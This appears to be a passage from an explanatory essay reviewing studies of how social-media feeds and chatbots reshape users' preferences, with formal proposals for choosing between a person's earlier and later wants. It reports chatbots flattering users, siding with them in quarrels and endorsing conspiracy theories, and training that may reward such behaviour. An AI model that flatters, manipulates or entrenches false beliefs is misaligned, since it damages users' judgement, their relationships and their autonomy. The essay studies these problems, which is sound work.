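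Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues traced this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media, and users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the researchers switched the algorithm off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts.

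This matters for interpreting the Meta results. Suppose a new feed raises the share of people who put immigration first from 30% to 35% in its first two months, and the change lasts. Researchers who switch the feed off for a random half of users three years later will find 35% in both halves and report no effect. But they will have tested only whether removing the feed reverses its influence, not whether it had any. The same thing may have happened on Facebook, but this is uncertain because the two platforms rank posts differently and the experiments took place three years apart.

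The X experiment nearly meets the standard for good evidence. It had a random comparison group, lasted long enough to rule out a passing mood, and measured how people ranked political issues, which is at least partly a preference. It also measured their views of the Trump investigations, but these are closer to beliefs and may have changed because people saw different facts. The researchers found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other side's supporters. A chronological feed is also only one possible baseline, since it shows people political content too.

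The experiment is the strongest evidence here that a system in ordinary use changes what people want, because it tested the feed that X was already giving its users. The 4.7-point shift amounts to about one user in 21, which is small for any individual but could matter in a close election.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment on X, in which the researchers changed the ranking themselves. They used language models to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For ten days, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people who had agreed to take part. Exposure to the posts affected how people felt about the other party and immediately made them sadder and angrier.

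Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization over seven weeks, but they compared two whole feeds, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially hostile kind of post. The two results are compatible. The Piccardi experiment lasted only ten days, and it measured feelings about opponents, which are not quite preferences. It mainly shows that a platform can change these feelings by reordering the posts already available.

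### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Researchers have more control when they study chatbots than when they study feeds, because they can change a model's personality and leave the rest of it much the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. While the model wrote, they added a pattern called a steering vector to its internal activity, which made it seek a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. They could set the dose anywhere from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it extremely warm.

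In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and randomly chose whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

They wanted to know whether how much people *liked* the chatbot would diverge from how much they *wanted* it. Psychologists use this distinction to study addiction, where people may keep craving something that gives them less and less pleasure. The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version with those who used a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

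| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling that it understands the user | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Adjusted for answers before the trial |

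People gradually tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the colder ones more, which explains why the gap in engagement shrank. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking models ended the month wanting AI companionship more than those who used the colder ones, by 3.2 to 8.5 points (95% confidence interval). Talking about emotional matters rather than policy increased this desire by a further 7.5 points.

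Everyone in the trial used some version of the chatbot, so part of the 5.8-point difference might come from cold models making people want AI companionship less. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one conversation. A month later, the model's warmth made no significant difference to how much they wanted AI companionship, which suggests that the effect needs repeated contact. People who talked to a model all month also wanted companionship more than those who had a single conversation, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

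The evidence that wanting diverged from liking is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot changed what people wanted. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People often feel sadder at a last meeting than at earlier ones, even if they have not become more dependent. Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose whether to spend a little time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Overall, 44% did, but on average the relationship-seeking models did not significantly raise the rate.

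Among individual participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will develop this pattern. This difference is only about four percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding model too. For people who also discussed emotional matters, the estimate is one more for every 11.

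A month of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm in this general population. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. People's stronger wish for companionship would be easier to defend if the warmer models had also made them happier.

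Most of the effects were greatest at a dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour and found it increasing. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots fall within the range they tested. A third of their participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

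The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people want, and it makes it plausible that this happens in everyday use. But the researchers decided how warm the model would be and how often people talked to it. They also recorded what participants said they would do, so it is unknown whether people went on to seek out AI companions.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots about their quarrels, where a flattering answer may affect someone else as well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' reported actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models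 took their side in 51% of cases.

They then tested the effect of such approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply. In the third, participants discussed a similar conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approving replies with those who got disapproving ones.

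| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed either outcome. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read disapproving ones.

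The experiments can't show that flattery makes people less willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. In the live chat, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. If people start at 5 on the scale, the difference would be the same whether the approving chatbot lowered their willingness to 4.5 or the disapproving one raised it to 5.5. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

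It is also unclear whether the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. Suppose Alice quarrels with her sister, and a chatbot convinces Alice that her sister was to blame. Alice will probably see less reason to apologise, even if she wants to be on good terms with her sister as much as ever. Her belief has changed, and better information about her sister's side might change it back. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

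The title's claim of "dependence" is based on one question, which people answered immediately after a single interaction. Those who got approval said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar problems, but nobody checked whether they did. Kirk and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the appeal of their warmer models had faded considerably after 20 sessions. People might tire of flattery in the same way, or they might keep wanting it after they stop enjoying it.

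Even so, the effect the experiments isolated could easily occur in ordinary use. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and people discuss real quarrels with those models every day. The researchers tested the commercial models between March and August 2025, so newer models may be better or worse.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their collaborators published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. On a four-level scale, the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases.

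They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. For value judgements, the potential is high when a user systematically leaves moral questions to the chatbot, for example by asking whether her partner is abusive and accepting its answer without question.

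Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

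They also searched for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief:

| What happened to the user | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Took actions that did not fit her values | 0.018% |
| Made value judgements that were not her own | None detected |

Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said the words were not their own. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed the theories when the conversation ended.

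The missing category is the one closest to a change in what people want. Its absence is weak evidence that such changes don't happen, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. For example, it would miss the change in Alice after she was soothed, because she now approves of burgers and would not complain.

By the standard for good evidence, the study is weaker than the experiments because it has no comparison group and examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time. People who discussed conspiracy theories with Claude often arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Some of them might have found confirmation elsewhere if Claude had refused. The study does add evidence that the flattery and deference researchers create in experiments also occur in ordinary use.

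Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and the people who rate conversations may also have changed. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

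### Did training favour the change?

A chatbot can change people even if training did not select it for doing so. Suppose users give flattering replies a thumbs-up because they like them immediately. Training on these ratings will favour flattery, which may gradually make users more certain of themselves. But users rewarded the flattery because they already liked it. To show that training favoured the change in users, researchers would need evidence that the changed users later gave higher ratings, and that these higher ratings made flattery more common.

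There is fair evidence for the first part of this story, that people reward behaviour that may change them. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms of disempowerment, and to conversations where they had visibly adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often than average where there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because these signs often included regret.

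The ratings are limited evidence because few people rate a conversation unless they feel strongly about it, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer. A user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may also give a high rating because the draft is good, whether or not it was wise to ask for it.

Companies also don't train directly on every thumbs-up, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the best of a growing number of these answers, which simulates increasingly strong training.

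If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as it had more answers to choose from. Their share hardly changed in either direction. This counts against the idea that training with such a model strongly favours disempowerment, at least at one company and on artificial prompts, but it also means the model did little to discourage it. The model judged each reply when the chatbot gave it, so the test could not detect any reward that comes later from a user whom the replies have changed.

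The evidence for feeds is no more direct. X's algorithm increased both engagement and conservative opinions, but the experiment does not show that the change in opinion caused the extra engagement. Users may have spent longer on X because the posts were livelier, and changed their views as a side effect. The clearest demonstrations that training can lead a model to find and exploit people's weaknesses still come from simulated users, while OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered people partly because users had rewarded flattery. Neither the simulations nor the GPT-4o case included a measurement of lasting change in what people wanted.

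A company could test the claim by training one version of a recommender in the usual way and another with Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method, which removes the reward for later changes in users. It would randomly assign new users to one version or the other and ask them what they wanted at the start and every few months afterwards. If people using the ordinary version changed more, and in directions that made them easier to please, the difference in training would be the most likely reason. Testing new users would avoid the problem with the Meta experiments, where the algorithm had already had years to affect everyone.

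## Which preferences should count when they conflict

Even if an experiment proved that a recommender had changed what its users want, the company running it would still have to decide whether the change was bad, and whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones.

Not every change in preferences creates a conflict. If Alice starts giving every meal two more points but ranks the meals as before, the same menu suits both versions of her. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Formally, let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the version of her with cognitive state $\theta$ judges every step. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximizes $EU_\theta$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, which includes every state that some policy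 could bring about, even if the system never uses that policy.

Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob and the converted Bob want opposite things from the system. Alice's move from soup to pasta may not involve such a conflict. In January she may have wanted soup only for as long as she liked it best, a kind of desire that Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, describes as conditional on its own persistence. That desire is compatible with serving pasta in June, provided the assistant's model of the world records that her tastes have changed. But if she wanted to keep eating soup even if her tastes changed, her January and June preferences do conflict. Developers could therefore remove some apparent conflicts by asking people what they would want if their tastes changed.

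### The same numbers for harm and help

When the conflict is real, the scores alone may not be enough to resolve it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. A nudge energises her, and she then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. If the trainer does nothing, she becomes tired again.

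| What the system does | Score before the person changes | Score after the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shows Bob conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Nudges Diana to exercise | −100 | +100 |

The two cases also have the same number of states and actions, and the same rules for moving between them. Any objective calculated from this structure therefore treats Bob and Diana alike. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana, but a system with such an objective can't do both. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

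One objection is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the theories are true and whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this missing information, but they doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice. The objection seems right, but the choice is still a moral one, because someone has to decide that truth and consent matter, and how much, before a developer can add them to the model.

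The developer of a single fitness app could make that decision by hand. A social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its developers need a rule that works acceptably in cases they have not thought of.

### Six more objectives

Real-time reward converts Bob, and initial reward keeps Derek writing poetry that he hates. Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others:

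| Objective | What the system looks for | Motive | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The highest total score when the person's preferences at the end judge every step | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob, even with a horizon of one step |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest total when each step is judged by the preferences she would probably have had by then without the system | Her preferences can develop, but the system gains nothing by changing them | Derek would have kept his ambition, so it makes him a poet |
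| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward among policies that leave the development of her preferences exactly as it would have been | It rules out influence altogether | It can never encourage Diana |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the present step, judged by her present preferences | A system that ignores the future has no reason to change her for later gain | It shows clickbait to users who still trust it |
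| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Some states of mind are better guides than others | If the developers pick Derek's early ambition, it makes him a poet |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | A policy that every possible version of her scores at least as high as inaction, with no further improvement available that costs no version anything | No version of her should be worse off because the system exists | It leaves Diana on the couch |

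Final reward gives an especially odd result in Derek's case. The best policy keeps him writing until the last step and then leaves him alone. His old ambition returns before the final evaluation, so he approves of all the years of writing, even though he hated them at the time.

Natural-shifts reward avoids lock-in, but it means giving up on helping people do better than they would have alone. Alice asked for help because she didn't trust her habits to improve on their own. Constrained real-time reward is even stricter. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so just telling Alice that her soup is salty could break the constraint.

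Privileged reward has a long history in philosophy. Ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, evaluates things as a perfectly informed and impartial observer would. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put Alice into such a state and ask her what she wants for dinner, so developers would have to guess. A more modest version would rely on her judgement when she is rested and sober. This seems reasonable when she wants pizza at midnight, but it does not help with Derek, who was presumably rested and sober both when he wanted to be a poet and when he regretted it.

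It can be unclear which objective a training method uses. If each word or word fragment in a chatbot's answer counts as a step, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because the annotator reads the whole answer before judging it. If each whole answer counts as a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training optimises only for the next answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are loose. But either way, the developers have taken a position on whose judgement counts, perhaps without noticing.

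### When every version of a person has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for avoiding that choice. It first removes every policy that some version of the person scores lower than inaction. A policy survives this test only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from the remaining policies, meaning that no other remaining policy scores higher for one version of the person without scoring lower for another. The method compares each version's scores only with each other, so a version that rates generously counts no more than one that rates strictly.

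It works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. With illustrative numbers:

| Who is judging | Taylor stays stuck | Taylor becomes a cook | Taylor becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better. But all three versions of Taylor think either career is better than staying stuck, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either one. The method doesn't specify which to choose.

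Most cases are less convenient. If just one version of the person thinks inaction is best, she can veto any policy she considers worse than inaction, however much the other versions would gain. The original Bob and the tired Diana both have this veto. Versions who will never exist can have it too. Suppose Alice's assistant could make her so afraid of doctors that she would oppose any reminder about a check-up. Even if it never does this, the fearful Alice is still in $\Theta$ and vetoes the reminders. A more persuasive assistant could bring about more cognitive states, so each of its policies would face more possible vetoes.

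Developers could exclude versions of Alice that only manipulation would produce, but they would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, which the method was supposed to avoid. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its developers should reconsider whether to build it. The advice is sensible for a news feed that can only make Bob worse, but it would also rule out many teachers and therapists. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably lead to inaction in most real situations, and that developers need a further way to evaluate preference changes.

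ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In one example, Charlie's assistant frightens him into drinking two units of water a day instead of one. The original Charlie wanted two. Anxious Charlie is unhappy with two, but he would be even less happy with one. Both therefore prefer the policy that makes him drink more, so ParetoUD allows it. Each version's scores treat his own level of anxiety as fixed, so neither set of scores includes the harm of *becoming* anxious.

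Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model. People can score what happens, but they can't directly score how their own preferences change. The paper suggests that letting them score these changes could help. Charlie could then say that he wants more water, but not if the assistant has to frighten him into wanting it.

### Giving each self a weight

Philosophers argued about conflicts between earlier and later selves long before AI assistants existed. Carroll and colleagues summarise several of their positions, beginning with Parfit's. He thought that a person could not, in practice, evaluate her life from a timeless standpoint, because everyone makes each judgement at some particular time. In what he called the present-aim theory, a person should act on the aims she has now and give no special weight to those she will have later. By this standard, Derek's lost ambition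 gives him no reason to keep writing.

That seems right for Derek, but the theory also lets Alice eat pizza tonight regardless of how it affects her tomorrow, provided she doesn't care about tomorrow now. It gives no weight to the rule she made in January unless she still cares about it. It is also a poor guide for a system that can change people's present aims, because after Bob's conversion it supports showing him more of the conspiracy theories he now wants to see.

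Richard Pettigrew's theory, from 2019, gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their scores. Suppose Alice is going to take up running by June whatever she does, and in January she can afford one of two plans:

| Plan for the year | Value to January Alice | Value to June Alice |
|---|---|---|
| A: strict low-salt meals | 10 | −5 |
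| B: a running coach | 0 | 8 |

If January Alice gets weight $w$ and June Alice gets the rest, plan A (the meals) is worth $10w - 5(1-w)$ and plan B (the coach) is worth $8(1-w)$. The plans are worth the same when $w = 13/23$, or about 0.57. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes the better plan from the coach (4 against 2.5) to the meals (4 against 3.2). Two people could agree about everything Alice will ever want and still recommend different plans because they disagree slightly about the weight.

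The answer also depends on whether both selves use the same scale. If June Alice doubles her ratings to −10 and 16 without changing her preferences, the point where the choice flips moves from 0.57 to 0.72. At a weight of 0.6, the coach now wins.

Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but they raise two objections. If people set new weights for each decision, their plans can become inconsistent. Suppose Alice always gives her present self a weight of 0.6. She chooses the meals in January, but by June her January self's weight has fallen to 0.4, and the coach wins by 4.8 to 1. She cancels the meals, although nothing unexpected has happened. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent this, but June Alice would then have to accept the weights that January Alice chose.

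Carroll and colleagues also object that a person's present preferences may already include how much she cares about her future selves, so adding a weight could count the same concern twice. Pettigrew answers this partly by distinguishing local utilities, which record what a person values at one time, from global utilities, which also take into account what she values at other times. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated cleanly in practice. For example, if Alice gives the meals a 10, she may already have considered that she will be tired of them by June.

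### When the choice decides who will judge it

So far, June Alice has had the same preferences whichever plan January Alice chose. Suppose instead that Alice will take up running only if she hires the coach, and that she will come to enjoy the meals if she chooses them.

| Plan | Value to January Alice | Value to Alice after the meals | Value to Alice after coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict low-salt meals | 10 | 6 | −5 |
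| B: a running coach | 0 | 1 | 8 |

One way to use the weights is to count only the later self that each plan would produce. At equal weights, the meals now win by 8 to 4, although the coach won before. The choice flips when January Alice's weight is about 0.17 instead of 0.57. But this method compares the judgements of two later selves, only one of whom will exist. If the runner judged both plans, she would prefer the coach by 13 points.

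Asking Alice afterwards doesn't help, because she will approve of whichever plan she chose. In 2019, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person it affects judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that this test can mislead if the nudge manipulated her into approving. He suggested requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues' requirement that every version of a person prefer the policy to inaction extends this idea to a long series of actions. The stricter test protects Bob, but it also rules out encouraging Diana, who objects beforehand.

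Weights alone can't protect a person from a system that can change her scores. Suppose influencing Alice lowers her present self's score by 10 points. If her present self has a weight of 0.9 and the influenced Alice has a weight of 0.1, a gain of more than 90 points for the influenced Alice outweighs the loss. For any present weight below 1, a large enough later gain will do the same, so a system using this rule has an incentive to make Alice extremely enthusiastic. A cap on scores would limit the problem, but the developers would have to decide how much enthusiasm it should allow.

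Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change who a person is, such as becoming a parent. The person can't fully know beforehand what the new life will be like, and living it may change what she cares about. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul concludes that there is no rational basis for making such choices. They also cite Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who similarly argued that a big decision can change the standards a person would use to judge it.

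The strongest reply to Paul's argument is that people can learn from others who have made the same choice. If 90 of 100 new parents are glad they had children, a person considering parenthood has good evidence about how she would probably feel. This reduces her uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether she should want to become someone who feels that way. A survey of people who came to believe a conspiracy theory might also find that 90 of 100 are glad they did. Paul's argument is a good reason for an assistant not to make such choices for people. It is less convincing as a claim that no choice can be better supported than another, since most people can see a difference between starting a family and joining a cult.

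Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which people form without intending to, typically by coming to want only what they can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If Alice's feed never shows her running clubs, she may stop wanting to join one. A system that satisfies all her remaining preferences would then look successful because it had narrowed them.

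But adjusting to limits is often healthy, and philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences are irrational. If Alice injures her knee and comes to prefer swimming, it would be cruel for her assistant to keep pursuing her old wish to run. In both cases she wants less running because less running is available to her. The cases differ in what limited her options and whether she understood the limit, but neither fact appears in her scores for running and swimming.

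### Judging how the change happened

These difficulties give some support to evaluating how a person's preferences changed without first deciding which version of her is right. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values are malleable. Her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The first requirement rules out what real-time reward does to Bob, and the second rules out reward lock-in.

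Ammann calls a preference change legitimate if the process behind it was acceptable, whatever the person ended up valuing. For example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, keeps listening and eventually loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't be why only Elsa's case seems wrong. Ammann argues that the difference is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows a stream of videos about it, and Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley's case is probably the most typical of the systems people use now.

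The best objection to Ammann's account is that people acquire many good values without directing the process. Children don't choose how their parents raise them, and adults pick up values from new friends without noticing. Being able to stop isn't always good either. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't go to the Sirens. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. It seems more useful as a list of warning signs than as a definition. A system that hides what it is doing and makes leaving hard deserves suspicion, even if some good teachers occasionally do the same.

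Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also move away from asking which preferences to satisfy. They argue that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their roles. A system with one task would follow standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow standards based on an ideal of what a good assistant does. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging clients who would rather stay on the couch, at least if they have signed up for it. It is not a news service's job to convert readers to conspiracy theories, even if they enjoy it afterwards.

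Roles give less guidance when people disagree about what they require. People have argued for centuries about how far a teacher should shape pupils' values, and there is hardly any tradition for how an AI companion should behave. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle Alice's case either, because a good human assistant might hold her to her January rule or let her drop it.

### Five conditions on influence

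*Constructive Alignment* tries to make standards for the process precise enough to put into a system's objective. The system looks for the policy with the highest estimated well-being, but it may choose only from policies that meet five conditions. Each can be tried on Bob:

| Condition | What it requires | Would converting Bob pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | His immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values don't conflict too much over time | Possibly, if they all change together |
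| Reflective endorsement | He does not strongly regret what happened when he looks back at the end | Yes |
| Bounded influence | His preferences stay close enough to how they would have developed under a baseline policy | Only if the limit is loose |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't make the factual beliefs behind his preferences less accurate on average | No, if the theories are false |
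| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what he wants, the more it keeps his options open | Probably not, if it keeps showing him the same material |

Encouraging Diana to exercise would meet the condition of epistemic integrity as long as the trainer told her the truth. The conditions can therefore distinguish the two cases, because they depend on information that the scores leave out. Using both conditions also avoids some of the weaknesses each has alone. Reflective endorsement is close to final reward and would allow Bob's conversion, but epistemic integrity would still rule it out.

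The condition on bounded influence needs more work. It measures influence at step $t$ as

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $d$ is a measure of distance between preferences. This compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose that under the baseline a reader's interest in politics would be 50 out of 100. If a feed is equally likely to push it to 0 or to 100, the average is still 50 and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect the difference, because it compares the probabilities of every possible course her preferences could take.

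The policy must also keep $\Delta_\theta(t)$ below a limit at every step, and its sum over all steps below a budget. *Constructive Alignment* presents the first limit as a way to control the speed of change, but the formula limits how far a person is from the baseline, however slowly she got there. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If Alice's assistant permanently raises her interest in vegetables by one point, that change uses up one point of the budget every week and exceeds a budget of 30 in the 31st week, even though the assistant has done nothing more to change her. Counting only new changes would fix this, although a lasting change may deserve to count for more than a brief one.

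Someone also has to choose the baseline against which influence is measured. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. But minimal intervention is a poor baseline if the person is already addicted or violent, because steering them away from addiction or violence would then count as influence to limit.

### Who sets the standard

*Constructive Alignment* presents its conditions as normative choices that are "not uniquely correct" and leaves open how to set their limits, so which preferences count depends largely on who makes these decisions.

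Companies are well placed to set the limits because they control the structure of the interaction as well as the trained model. *Constructive Alignment* separates a system's actions from this structure, which includes how the system presents information and what options it gives people. A feed that never ends can influence people even if each recommendation in it is harmless. But companies also earn money from some of the changes they would be limiting. Carroll and colleagues warn that their examples assume a developer who cares only about users' welfare, and that even this developer has no fully satisfactory solution.

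Users could set the standard themselves. Alice could tell her assistant in January which of her habits it may try to change, how hard it may push and when it should ask her again. This respects her judgement better than a company's default would, and it suits goals like diet and exercise. It works less well if the system has already influenced her, because she would base the limits on preferences it helped to form. Her choices may also affect other people, as when a chatbot persuades her not to apologise to her sister.

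Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on the standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, so nobody would need to combine everyone's preferences into one objective. The stakeholders' preferences would still change, however, and well-funded groups may dominate the negotiation. But people can often agree on a fair procedure while disagreeing about the result. Doctors, users and companies might never agree on whether Alice should still avoid pizza in June, but they might agree that her assistant should tell her when it is trying to change her habits, and that it should stop if she asks it to on three mornings in a row.

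## Correcting the objective and keeping control

A developer who chooses the wrong standard can still limit the damage by noticing the mistake and replacing the objective. If Alice's assistant keeps serving soup for a few weeks after she starts to prefer pasta, the mistake is a nuisance that asking her again will fix. The same mistake is much more serious if nobody can fix it. People lose control of a system when they can no longer stop it, or change what it pursues, before it does serious harm.

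### Updating the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much a person can lose if nobody ever updates the proxy, but they also prove that regular updates can prevent this loss. In the version of their model with updates, the person inspects the world at fixed intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. She still can't include everything she values in any proxy.

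Updates alone don't guarantee that the person benefits. Before the first inspection, a system could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits in order to slightly increase something the proxy includes. Without further assumptions, the best the person can guarantee herself is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. They also assume smooth functions with diminishing returns.

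Their Theorem 3 shows that the person's proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the scarce resource would currently do her the most good. If she values these correctly, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises her true utility, as long as the world stays close to its present state. Further away, the sensitivities change and other attributes may matter more. If the state moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$, it can travel up to $\varepsilon\delta$ between inspections, and the guarantee has to hold over that whole distance.

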